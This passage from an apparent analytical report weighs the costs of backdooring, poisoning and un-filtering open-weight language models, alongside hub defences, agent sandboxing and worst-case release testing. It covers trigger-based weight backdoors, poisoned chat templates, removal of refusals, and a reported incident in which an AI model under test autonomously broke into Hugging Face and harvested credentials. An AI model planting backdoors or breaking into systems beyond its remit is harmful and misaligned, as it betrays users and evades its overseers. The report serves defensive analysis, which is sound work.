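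If rebuilding a file took an hour on a machine that rents for $2, a hub could check one file from each of the 198 repositories for about $400. This would reduce D for dishonest repackagers, but not for anyone who altered the weights before compression. An exact copy of a backdoored uncensored model would pass, and so would a model built to misbehave only after compression.

### What Hugging Face checks now

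A hub can make attacks harder in ways that users can't, because it controls who uploads and what appears in search results. VirusTotal (2025), which runs files through many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on Hugging Face's file pages. But KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion parameters, so its weights would take up 2.25 GB even at two bits each.

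Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists several changes made in the months before the autumn campaigns. Since May, users have been able to limit a search to original models, hiding every fine-tune, adapter, merge and compressed copy. Since June, developers have been able to publish from automated build systems without storing a permanent key there, and companies can create separate accounts with limited permissions for automated work. The last two changes leave credential thieves with less to steal, but malware already running inside the build system may still be able to publish in the developer's name while it is there.

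On 3 September NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies don't expect to complete the deal until the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026), so NVIDIA has had little time to change anything. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every developer and says NVIDIA can help with safety and model evaluation. He doesn't mention signing or account checks, although NVIDIA could bring its experience from NGC.

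### Blocking the cheap methods

Hugging Face could start by having a specialist read the 3,130 distinct templates in its GGUF files. At five minutes each, this would take about 260 hours and cost $13,000. After that, the specialist would only have to read new templates. Hugging Face would have to repeat the check whenever a publisher changes a file, because Mir2k's templates were harmless for the first few days.

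Attached malware is even easier to block. Düzgün points out that Safetensors, another common format for weights, doesn't allow it, because its loader rejects any file containing more data than the header accounts for. Hugging Face could apply the same rule to GGUF uploads with almost no effort. Düzgün's scan found its five models with these same two checks. Running both on every upload would force attackers to alter weights instead, which takes more work and so raises L. The fake Qwen2 models used neither method, so the hub would have to inspect the programs that come with models to stop them.

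### Making accounts cost more

If Hugging Face kept new publishers out of its search results for two weeks, an impatient attacker like Mir2k would have to buy an older account. At the imaginary attacker's price of $300, the account would have added about 15 cents to the cost of each of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads, which is roughly what the fake Qwen2 campaign earned per download. But the game-cheat campaign showed that attackers can get older accounts.

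The delay would hurt honest newcomers, especially those who want to publish a compressed copy of a new model on the day of its release. A limit of 100 downloads a day for the first two weeks might be fairer. It would have held Mir2k to about 500 downloads in the account's first five days, and many honest newcomers would never reach it. But attackers could open 20 accounts to get around the limit, or run a script that uses up a competitor's daily allowance.

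Checking publishers' identities would mainly raise E, the expected penalty. If it increased the imaginary attacker's chance of losing $20,000 from 1% to 5%, E would rise from $200 to $1,000, or by 40 cents per download. If each check cost $2, checking all of Hugging Face's 18 million users would cost $36 million, while checking only the 1,303 accounts that Sokhansanj found publishing uncensored models would cost about $2,600. But some honest publishers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Criminals can also pass the checks with stolen documents, and a state can issue real documents to an invented person.

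### Removing models and warning users

Hugging Face disabled all five of Düzgün's models within about two days of his scan, but finding them took longer, and an outsider found them. Suppose the imaginary attacker would get 40 downloads a day for 50 days. If the hub removes the model on the tenth day, total downloads (D) fall from 2,000 to 400 and income falls from $500 to $100. The costs stay about the same, at $1,530 including Mada's $30 for computing, so each download would have to earn $3.83 for the attacker to break even.

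Keeping one person on duty around the clock at $50 an hour would cost the hub about $440,000 a year. An attacker can upload again after a removal, as the fake Qwen2 campaign showed, but then has to win back users, as booters did when they returned after police seizures.

A takedown doesn't help people who already have the file unless somebody tells them. The hub can e-mail users who were logged in when they downloaded it, but many people download without an account. Programs such as LM Studio and Ollama could reach more of them by comparing each model's hash with a shared list of known malicious files before loading it. KIberblick's staff made such a comparison by hand for a suspect model on Ollama. They looked up the file's hash without downloading the model and found that it exactly matched one of Düzgün's five.

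Changing one byte of a file gives it a different hash, so an attacker can easily keep a new upload off such a list. Copies that people have already saved would stay on it, so the list would lower a, the share of downloads that anyone runs, even after the hub has removed the model. It would not help people whose passwords the attacker had already stolen.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The more security depends on a single hub, the more an attacker gains by breaking into it. An intruder who could change gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face would not need a trusted account or an imitation of the model. At 25 cents per download, the intruder would earn $750,000 from 3 million downloads in a month.

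An intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data and run programs on one machine. The intruder then collected credentials there and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions and adds that the intruder reached the systems that store the company's source code.

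The intruder was an AI model that OpenAI was testing, and it acted on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). It gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials that Hugging Face's services used. In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published software was clean. It said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models on its site.

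Afterwards, Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its servers. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes, including at weekends. As a precaution, it advised all users to replace their access keys.

Signatures are most useful when an attacker breaks into Hugging Face itself. If developers sign their models with keys that Hugging Face does not hold, users can check a file without trusting the hub. A badge on the model's page doesn't offer this protection, because an intruder who can alter the model might be able to alter the badge too. Spreading models across several hubs would limit the damage from one break-in, but each hub would then need its own checks.

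### Limiting what an agent can do

The machine that processed the malicious dataset could access credentials for other systems. A coding agent running one of the poisoned models that Minnich and colleagues warn about can expose a company to the same risk. A company that can't rule this out can still make sure the attacker's commands achieve little.

Credentials matter most, because thieves can sell or reuse them. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two malicious versions of Microsoft's own software for building agents, published in November 2026, that stole keys to Microsoft's cloud and to automated build systems as soon as Python started. A backdoored agent could look for the same keys, but it would find far less if the company using it ran it in a container, a closed-off environment on the machine, with only a short-lived key to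 the one project it was working on.

The company can also restrict the agent's network access to a short list of addresses. timdedid's attack would fail if the agent couldn't reach the attacker's server. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) explains that Zeng and colleagues' method plants only a short payload. An attacker who wanted to do something complicated would therefore probably have to fetch the rest over the network. If the list includes a package registry, some risk remains, as the npm attacks showed.

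Restricting commands takes more effort. A company can allow only a fixed set, such as running tests, or require a person to approve each one. If a developer approves 50 commands a day and spends 30 seconds on each, that takes 25 minutes a day, or about $5,200 a year at $50 an hour. The developer may also stop reading the commands before approving them. Setting up a container and a list of permitted addresses might take one day and cost $400, so it makes sense to do that first.

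All these limits reduce v, the gain per triggered victim. If limits on agents cut the share of victims who yield a $500 login from one in ten to one in a hundred, v falls from $50 to $5, and the imaginary attacker earns 2.5 cents per download instead of 25. If only half of users adopt the limits, the attacker earns about 14 cents per download.

Limits on agents don't help against Mir2k's models, whose replies prompted the user to run the command, or against a coding model that adds hidden security weaknesses to code. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so the limits can't stop it from adding a weakness. The company has to rely on people and tests to find the weakness before it uses the code.

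### Who pays for each measure

The costs below are rough and rest on the assumptions above.

| Measure | Who pays | Rough cost | Effect on the formula | Attackers it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, with the hub checking | Developers and the hub | About $50 to set up, then minutes per model | Lowers D for impostors; raises T for hijackers | Strangers using their own names; dishonest insiders |
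| Rebuilding compressed copies | The hub or volunteers | $2 per file | Lowers D for dishonest repackagers | Anyone who alters weights before compression |
| Checking templates and attached data | The hub | $13,000, then the cost of reading new templates | Raises L | Anyone who alters weights |
| Delaying new accounts | Honest newcomers | Two weeks with few downloads | Raises T | Owners of older accounts |
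| Checking publishers' identities | The hub | $2 per publisher, plus the loss of anonymity | Raises E | States; people with convincing false documents |
| Fast removal and shared hash lists | Hubs and makers of loading programs | $440,000 a year for one person always on duty | Lowers D and a | Thieves who finish before anyone notices |
| Limits on agents | Companies that use agents | $400 to set up; $5,200 a year per developer for manual approval | Lowers v | Attackers who plant weaknesses in code or persuade users to run commands |

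A patient state could get past all of these measures. It could publish useful models under an invented name for two years, much as Jia Tan built trust by contributing to xz, and then release one that adds a subtle weakness to a single organisation's code. The signature would be valid, the template would be clean and the agent would stay within its permissions.

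## Who gains from cheap tampering: a worked comparison

Whether a backdoor costs $30 or $3,000 to make hardly matters to a state that can wait two years, but it may matter a great deal to other attackers. A single calculation, combining the measured figures with a few labelled guesses, shows how much.

### What each download has to earn

The calculation is for a hypothetical attacker who puts a backdoor in a model's weights and gets as many downloads as Düzgün counted for five malicious models in November. Two attackers were behind those models, and neither had altered any weights, so it is an assumption that one attacker with a weight backdoor would get as many.

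| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $100 | Measured: upper end of the 2026 experiments |
| Labour | 40 hours at $50, or $2,000 | Assumed |
| Trusted account and expected penalty | Nothing | Left out at first |
| Downloads | 2,428 | Measured: hub's count on 27 November |
| Share of downloads that somebody runs | 25% | Assumed |
| Share of running copies that meet the trigger | 2% | Assumed |

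If computing is the only cost, the break-even value is $100 / 2,428, or about 4 cents per download. Adding labour raises it to $2,100 / 2,428, or about 86 cents. The lower figure applies only to people who already have the skill and count their time as free.

Criminals who only want access to computers can buy it. In 2010 a malware installation in the United States or Britain cost 10 to 18 cents. In 2022 a seller known as ruzki charged $70 per thousand installations worldwide, according to The Hacker News' *PrivateLoader and Ruzki Pay-Per-Install Services* (2022). SecureLayer7's *researchers discover a connection between ruzki pay per install services and privateloader* adds that a thousand installations cost $300 in Europe and $1,000, or $1 each, in the United States.

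At 86 cents per download, the backdoored model looks slightly cheaper than an installation on an American computer, but not every download leads to an infection. Buyers in the market that Caballero and colleagues studied paid only for installations on distinct computers. If people run a quarter of the downloads, the attacker has paid $3.46 per running copy. If 2% of those copies encounter the trigger, the attacker gets 12 victims at a cost of $173 each.

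Fogel and colleagues point out that any application built on a tampered file passes the backdoor on to its users, so one download can also expose many people. A single developer running a public chatbot on the file could expose more people than the other 2,427 downloads, but nobody has reported whether any downloaded copy ended up in such a service.

Pay-per-install services still operate. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated one in *Untracked Nightmares* (2026) and found more than 10,000 versions of its installer. The service reached young gamers through at least 11 YouTube channels, and office workers through fake downloads of ordinary software. Some of the infected machines belonged to governments. An attacker can therefore get into a workplace without a tampered model, and needs one only if the aim is to corrupt what the model writes.

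### Labour and downloads matter more than computing

| Change | Total cost | Downloads | Break-even value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,100 | 2,428 | 86 cents | – |
| Computing costs half as much | $2,050 | 2,428 | 84 cents | −2% |
| Computing is free | $2,000 | 2,428 | 82 cents | −5% |
| Labour takes half as long | $1,100 | 2,428 | 45 cents | −48% |
| Downloads halve | $2,100 | 1,214 | $1.73 | +100% |
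| Model stays online for 30 days | $2,100 | 11,700 | 18 cents | −79% |
| AI agent does 90% of the labour | $330 | 2,428 | 14 cents | −84% |

The 30-day row is based on downloads continuing at the pace of Mir2k's two models, about 390 a day, though interest in a new upload may fade sooner. Still, time online is probably the best financial argument for altering weights, since a backdoor that nobody can read in the file may stay up much longer than a poisoned template.

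In the last row, the attacker spends four hours supervising the agent and $30 on its fees, roughly the most that a completed run cost in the experiments on vision-language models. Some supervision seems necessary, because the agent JFrog caught in November published its own keys. ThreatRoundup reports that, besides its phishing server, that agent was running a pool of relays that hide the source of internet traffic. Its operator could therefore spread a few hours of supervision over several attacks.

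The imaginary attacker in the earlier example earned 25 cents per download. At that rate, an attack made by hand needs 8,400 downloads to break even, while one made with an agent needs only 1,320, fewer than Mir2k got in five days. If the attacker also needs a $300 account and faces an expected penalty of $200, the agent-made attack needs 3,320 downloads to cover its $830 cost, 60% of which comes from the account and the penalty.

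Rival attackers can use agents too. If ten attackers each spend $330 and split the same 2,428 downloads, each gets about 243, and the break-even value rises to $1.36 per download. Cheap labour could therefore lead to many more tampered models without making the typical attacker any richer.

### Five kinds of attacker

In 2024 the research institute RAND sorted the attackers who might steal an AI company's weights into five classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The weakest class is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and it also includes insiders, who have less money but better access. The two strongest classes are mainly states, with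 budgets of up to $10 million and $1 billion for a single operation.

The attacker classes describe theft, and nobody has to steal open weights, so they fit tampering only roughly. But even the weakest class could pay for $100 of computing ten times over, so something other than the price of computing must have kept these attackers out.

| Attacker | What used to exclude them | Has it fallen? | What they gain |
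|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Skill | Yes, a lot | A working backdoor, but seldom an income |
| Volume criminal | Cheaper ways to make money | No, those got cheaper too | Little from altered weights |
| Criminal with one chosen target | Labour spent on a single victim | Yes, if agents can do the work | More attempts for the same money |
| State service | Little except time and access | Labour yes, waiting no | More operations at once |
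| Insider or model developer | Risk of getting caught | No | Almost nothing new |

A hobbyist who counts an evening as free pays $130 for the computing and the agent. TechRepublic's *What It Costs to Hire a Hacker on the Dark Web* (2026) lists a stolen Gmail account at $60. If one in ten of 12 triggered victims yields such an account, the income is about $73. The hobbyist loses $57, which may be acceptable for a hobby. The loss could be larger, because asking prices on criminal forums are often higher than what sellers get.

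Volume criminals could poison a template instead of altering the weights. If writing and testing the template takes ten hours, it costs $500, or 21 cents per download. With an agent, it might take one hour and $10 in fees, or 2.5 cents per download, while altered weights would still cost 14 cents. Agents therefore help these criminals but give them no new reason to alter the weights.

The calculation is different for a criminal who targets one company. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeted attackers need victims whose wealth is visible and far above average. Suppose the attacker spends 120 hours learning which models the company uses and building a backdoor for its code. Including computing, this costs $6,100. According to TechRepublic's list, administrator access to a company's network could be worth tens of thousands of dollars. If it is worth $30,000,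 the attack needs about a 20% chance of success to break even.

With an agent doing 90% of the work, the cost drops to $730, and a 2.4% chance of success is enough. The original $6,100 would now pay for eight attempts. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Among attackers who want money, these attackers gain the most.

Attackers can also buy access to a company that somebody else has already gained. Brokers who sell such access received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, while ransomware victims paid $820 million, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis that ThreatCluster quotes. A gang willing to rob any company probably doesn't need a backdoored model, but an attacker after a particular company might need one if no broker sells access to it.

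Computing is a negligible expense for states, since $100 is 0.001% of a $10 million budget. RAND adds that states build tools once and reuse them, so the next attack costs much less than the first. If an operation costs $460,000, the high estimate for xz, and one in ten succeeds, each success must be worth at least $4.6 million to the state, or $2.3 million if agents halve the labour.

A state can also use mass distribution to target very few victims. In 2017 a suspected state attacker tampered with CCleaner, a popular privacy tool, apparently to spy on 12 technology companies, according to a post on the BreachExchange mailing list. National security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against tampering by states than against tampering by thieves.

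An insider at the developer of gpt-oss-120b would reach 3 million downloads in a month. Making the backdoor costs $2,100, or 0.07 cents per download. But if the insider has a 10% chance of losing a career worth $2 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, and the insider would need to gain 6.7 cents per download to break even. Using an agent would reduce that amount by less than 1%. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

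A developer may also want influence instead of money. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues studied what a company could do to its own model in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained Llama 2 to speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and had another model score its answers from 0 (not negative) to 1. The original model averaged 0.13. The most effective method, which trained on answers written by GPT-4, raised the score on OpenAI to as much as 0.53. Training the model to be more favourable hardly worked, and the best average was 0.10, probably because its answers were already positive.

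Control over the training data gave the builder a clear advantage. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score on OpenAI was 0.15 when 5% of the examples were poisoned and 0.58 when all of them were. Someone who plants web pages for a developer to collect can't poison anywhere near all of the examples. Most of the biased models also did about as well as the original on a general knowledge test, so a customer comparing test scores would notice little difference.

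Das and colleagues could weaken the bias afterwards, but only by making the model less capable or using much more computing. Removing a favourable bias sometimes left the model more negative than it was at the start. A developer could do all this before 2026, and cheaper tampering by strangers doesn't change what the developer stands to lose if customers find out.

### Which defences do most per dollar

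Some defences raise the break-even value by increasing the attacker's costs or cutting downloads. Others reduce the attacker's earnings. Halving earnings hurts an attacker as much as doubling the break-even value, so the two count equally in the rankings.

The first ranking is for volume crime, with costs over one year. Most figures come from the earlier estimates of each defence's cost. The new assumptions are that a poisoned template takes ten hours, that a private scanner stops half of backdoored models before anyone downloads them, and that a delay costs each of 1,000 honest newcomers $50.

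| Defence against volume crime | Cost | Rise in break-even value | Rise per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking templates and attached data | $13,000 | 320%, for attackers who must switch to weights | 25% |
| Checking identities of uncensored-model publishers | $2,600 | 38% | 15% |
| Scanning new uncensored models privately | $10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Fast removal | $440,000 | 400% | 0.9% |
| Limits on agents, adopted by half of 607 users | $121,000 | 82% | 0.7% |
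| Delaying new accounts | $50,000 | 14% | 0.3% |
| Signing official models | About $50 per model | None for strangers using their own names | 0% |

The order of the top three could easily change. If writing a template took 20 hours instead of ten, checking templates would drop from first to third. The top three's lead over the rest is more reliable because it is more than tenfold. The $2,600 figure for the identity check also understates the burden, because it leaves out the loss of anonymity.

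The second ranking is for one company with ten developers, facing the attacker who spends $6,100 on it. It assumes that limits on agents make the attack succeed a tenth as often and that manual approval of commands halves its chance of success. It also assumes that this attacker has practised against public scanners, so a scan catches only one backdoor in ten.

| Defence against a targeted attack | Cost | Rise in what a success must be worth | Rise per $1,000 |
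|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agents | $400 | 900% | 2,250% |
| Using only signed models from approved publishers | $400 | 660%, if gaining trust costs another $40,000 | 1,640% |
| Scanning the model before use | $50 | 11% | 220% |
| Checking publishers' identities | $2,600, paid by the hub | 13% | 5% |
| Approving each command by hand | $52,000 a year | 100% | 2% |
| Checking templates, or fast removal | $13,000 or $440,000, paid by the hub | About none | 0% |

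Limits on agents rank first against a targeted attack and fifth against volume crime. One reason is that a company can protect itself by spending $400, while reducing a volume criminal's income means persuading hundreds of users to spend $400 each. The other is that fast removal works less well against a targeted attacker. Losing four-fifths of the downloads ruins a volume criminal, but a targeted attacker needs only one copy in the right place, and a backdoor that responds only to one company's code gives nobody else a reason to report it.

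Either top ranking could change. Limits on agents do nothing against a model that writes subtle security weaknesses into code, so a company facing that attack should start with the approved list. The list may also take more than a day to set up. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that no standard integrity check works across platforms.

### The figures most worth measuring

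The largest unknown is how often triggers appear. If the share of running copies that meet the trigger ranges from 0.1% to 50%, the cost per victim ranges from about $3,460 down to $7. The gain per victim might vary by a factor of 100, for example from $5 to $500. Total cost varies about twentyfold if labour takes between 4 and 120 hours. A tenfold error in the price of computing, from $10 to $100, changes the total by only about 4%.

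Makers of programs such as LM Studio could ask users for permission to count how often they open a given model file. With similar permission, researchers could publish a harmless model that records how often a context such as payment code comes up. These counts would replace two of the guesses in the calculation, but they would not show which of the victims who set off the trigger are worth robbing.

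Attackers have the same difficulty. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that as worthwhile victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops sharply. Suppose following up each triggered copy costs $20 and one in ten yields $500. The attacker makes an average of $30 per copy. If only one in 40 yields $500, the attacker loses an average of $7.50 per copy and would do better to ignore them all. Insurers and the companies that clean up after break-ins probably have the best records of what victims lost, though a victim's loss can be much larger than the attacker's gain.

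Labour would be the easiest to measure. Mada reports the fastest training run to the minute but describes the human work only as an afternoon. Researchers who plant backdoors could record their hours, including failed attempts, and have someone less experienced repeat the work.

### Rare and very large harms

Expected profit is a poor guide to damage, because an attack can fail financially and still be a disaster. NotPetya was meant to destabilise Ukraine, according to the BreachExchange post, but it also hit the Danish shipping group Maersk and the law firm DLA Piper. The AI that broke into Hugging Face in July was not after money either. If it had altered a popular model, nobody could have judged the harm from the cost of making the change.

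Such events can account for most of the average loss. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that a tampered model causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, the same as from 100 volume campaigns that each force 2,000 people to spend an hour checking their work, at $50 an hour. Three years without a disaster wouldn't rule out this risk, because even if disasters happened once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

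The best reply is to use different methods for different targets. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* makes its economic argument about criminals who prey on ordinary internet users, and accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings. Profit is a reasonable guide to protecting millions of downloaders, but the most popular models, the hubs' own servers and organisations such as power companies also need protection from attacks that would never make a profit. Half of all downloads go to 2,875 models, and specialist checks at $1,000 a year for each would cost about $2.9 million. Against an expected loss of $10 million, the checks would be worth the money if they prevented at least 29% of it.

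This reply works well for states, which could already afford to tamper with models and will barely change their behaviour because of a $30 backdoor. It works less well for someone who wants to cause damage, doesn't care about money and used to lack the skill. An agent could cut that person's cost to $130, and no break-even value applies to them. The remaining obstacles are getting the model onto machines that matter and perhaps the fear of prison.

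## Open release: what developers can build in and what governments can ask

Hubs and users can act on a model only once it is public, but its developer can act earlier. The developer can train the model so that later changes are slow or expensive, or find out before release what a hostile user could turn it into. Governments can require either, and they can also regulate the people who alter models after release. Most of this work concerns people who want a dangerous model for their own use. A backdoor harms someone else, who runs the model without knowing the backdoor is there, so measures against deliberate misuse may do little against backdoors.

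### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Tamper resistance is training meant to make later harmful modification slow or expensive. Developers have mostly tried to add it after the model has acquired its knowledge. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well this works on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences from published research. They tampered with each model in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each. They got every model to give harmful answers that scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while each model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test.

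The inventors of defences against tampering often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. They worked with weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A program searched every training document for words on a blocklist and flagged those with at least two. The strict version dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

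The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those subjects. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences.

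The models could still use a passage containing the answer if they were given one, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Adding one of the older defences helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

Filtering also doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological text in the training data for gpt-oss-120b and saw no clear effect on what the model knew. Casper and colleagues conclude that the result may depend on how a developer filters the data, which is hard to check because companies rarely publish how much they removed.

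### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Running ten thousand steps is cheap. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which comes to $170 at $5 an hour for each processor. That is close to the $200 that some people give as the price of undoing the filter. The true price may be lower, because O'Brien's team ran four attacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the 17 hours as the total for all four and put a single attack at about $50.

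O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect the training data to be the harder part. The research dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If it cost $20,000, computing would be 0.25% of the bill. Computing would then be the smallest expense for an attacker who wants forbidden knowledge, as it is for one who plants a backdoor. But once someone publishes a suitable dataset, other attackers can use it for free.

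Maiwald's team trained models that predict the building blocks of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses. The team had the missing data at hand when it undid this filtering. The filter had a stronger effect on larger models and cost more to undo, but even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, undoing it cost at most about $80. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, it would be roughly $1,800 to $3,100 for a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. That is a long extrapolation from a different kind of model, but even the higher figure is within the $10,000 that RAND allows a single capable professional.

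Some of the measured resistance may not be real. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of O'Brien's filtered model so that it gave the same answers but learned faster. After a short attack, the original filtered model answered 45% of unseen biology questions correctly and the rewritten version answered 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. The researchers also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly, until it seemed more resistant than the filtered one.

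Rosati's team call the original result an artefact, but their data don't fully support that claim. A six-point gap remained, each figure averages only three runs, and the attack lasted 293 steps, while O'Brien's lasted up to 10,000. The experiment does show that a count of training steps is poor evidence that a model is safe. A developer could make a model look resistant without removing anything from it, and an attacker could reverse that with almost no effort.

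Other researchers are trying to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single words and word fragments works better than removing whole documents, with larger gains in larger models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text, then used part of it to make the model worse at predicting medical writing, taking one such step after every 50 normal training steps. With about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an ordinary model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

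Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack costs very little. If fine-tuning O'Brien's model on 305 million tokens costs $50, fine-tuning a model one-seventh the size on 2.09 million tokens would cost about five cents. The two experiments measured different things, since predicting medical text is easier to relearn than answering hard biology questions. But Glarou and Jaggi have so far shown only that their method multiplies a tiny cost, and nobody knows whether the factor holds, or keeps growing, in models a hundred times larger.

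### Why filtering does little against backdoors

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. For example, filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic again.

A backdoor is a learned tendency that can rely on skills a model already has. Mada's five coding models could already write a line to a log and recognise Linux kernel code, and the backdoor training only taught them to connect the two. A model needs to recognise security weaknesses to repair them as well as to add them, so a developer who filtered out that knowledge would ruin the product. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for hacking in general, where attack and defence use the same skills.

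A developer could instead try to make a model resist every kind of fine-tuning. If this worked and made training 20 times as expensive, Mada's $30 would become $600. In the earlier comparison, with $2,000 of labour and 2,428 downloads, the break-even value would rise from 84 cents to $1.07 per download. Honest users would pay the same extra $570, though, and being able to adapt a model is a main reason for choosing an open one. The attacker could avoid the cost by picking another model or by rewriting the chat template.

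A better defense against backdoors is for developers to publish their own compressed copies, so that laptop users don't need a stranger's. If compressing a model takes an hour on a machine that rents for $2 an hour, ten versions cost $20, and the developer can cover them all with one signature. This takes downloads away from attackers and has no downside for honest users. It wouldn't help people who want an uncensored model, since few developers will publish one.

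### Testing the worst case before release

Developers usually test the model they are about to publish, but when the weights are open, those tests don't cover the changes other people will make to it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the most dangerous version it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

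They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it material from specialists, including lab procedures with planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology training helped, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. The hacking practice made little difference. Neither this model nor o3 completed an attack without hints in any of five simulated computer networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices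 meaningful help to create a known threat.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published results that others could compare with their own and named several ways a real attacker might do better. For example, it had not put the filtered biology text back into the training data, and it ran the model with simple software. Its conclusion is also more than a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to Stokel-Walker, the model wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts.

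Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security companies tried it first, then customers could use it on Z.AI's own servers, and the weights came last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write, recommends staged release for models of intermediate risk. This gives defenders time to repair their software, but the developer has no control after the weights are released. By early October, copies of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed were on Hugging Face.

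Tse's group also want worst-case tests to cover backdoor insertion. A developer would learn very little from such a test, because every model would fail it. Mada needed about $30 to backdoor gpt-oss-120b, a model for which OpenAI assumed a budget over 30,000 times larger, and all four other models failed as well. OpenAI asked what somebody could do with the model, which depends on how capable it is, whereas almost any model that people can fine-tune can learn a trigger.

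### Harm beyond what already exists

OpenAI's second reason for its decision was that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the risk that open models add. Before showing what open models add, a researcher should name the threat and the likely attacker, and describe the risk and defences that exist without those models. The researcher should then ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against and state what remains uncertain. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their analysis, open models added little risk when used to search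 for software weaknesses, but a lot when used to make sexual images of real people without consent. Their assessment of software weaknesses dates from February 2024, well before models like GLM-5.3.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss growth in the total risk. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but ten releases increase the danger by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heated water. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

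One more open model adds almost nothing to an attacker's ability to plant backdoors, because older models remain available and are just as easy to alter. But a popular release increases demand for copies. Suppose a new model gets 3 million downloads a month, and 1% of the people who want it end up with an attacker's copy. At 25 cents each, those 30,000 downloads would earn $7,500, while the hypothetical attacker's costs were about $1,530. The added backdoor risk of a release therefore depends less on the model's abilities than on how many people get it from strangers. Official compressed copies would reduce that number.

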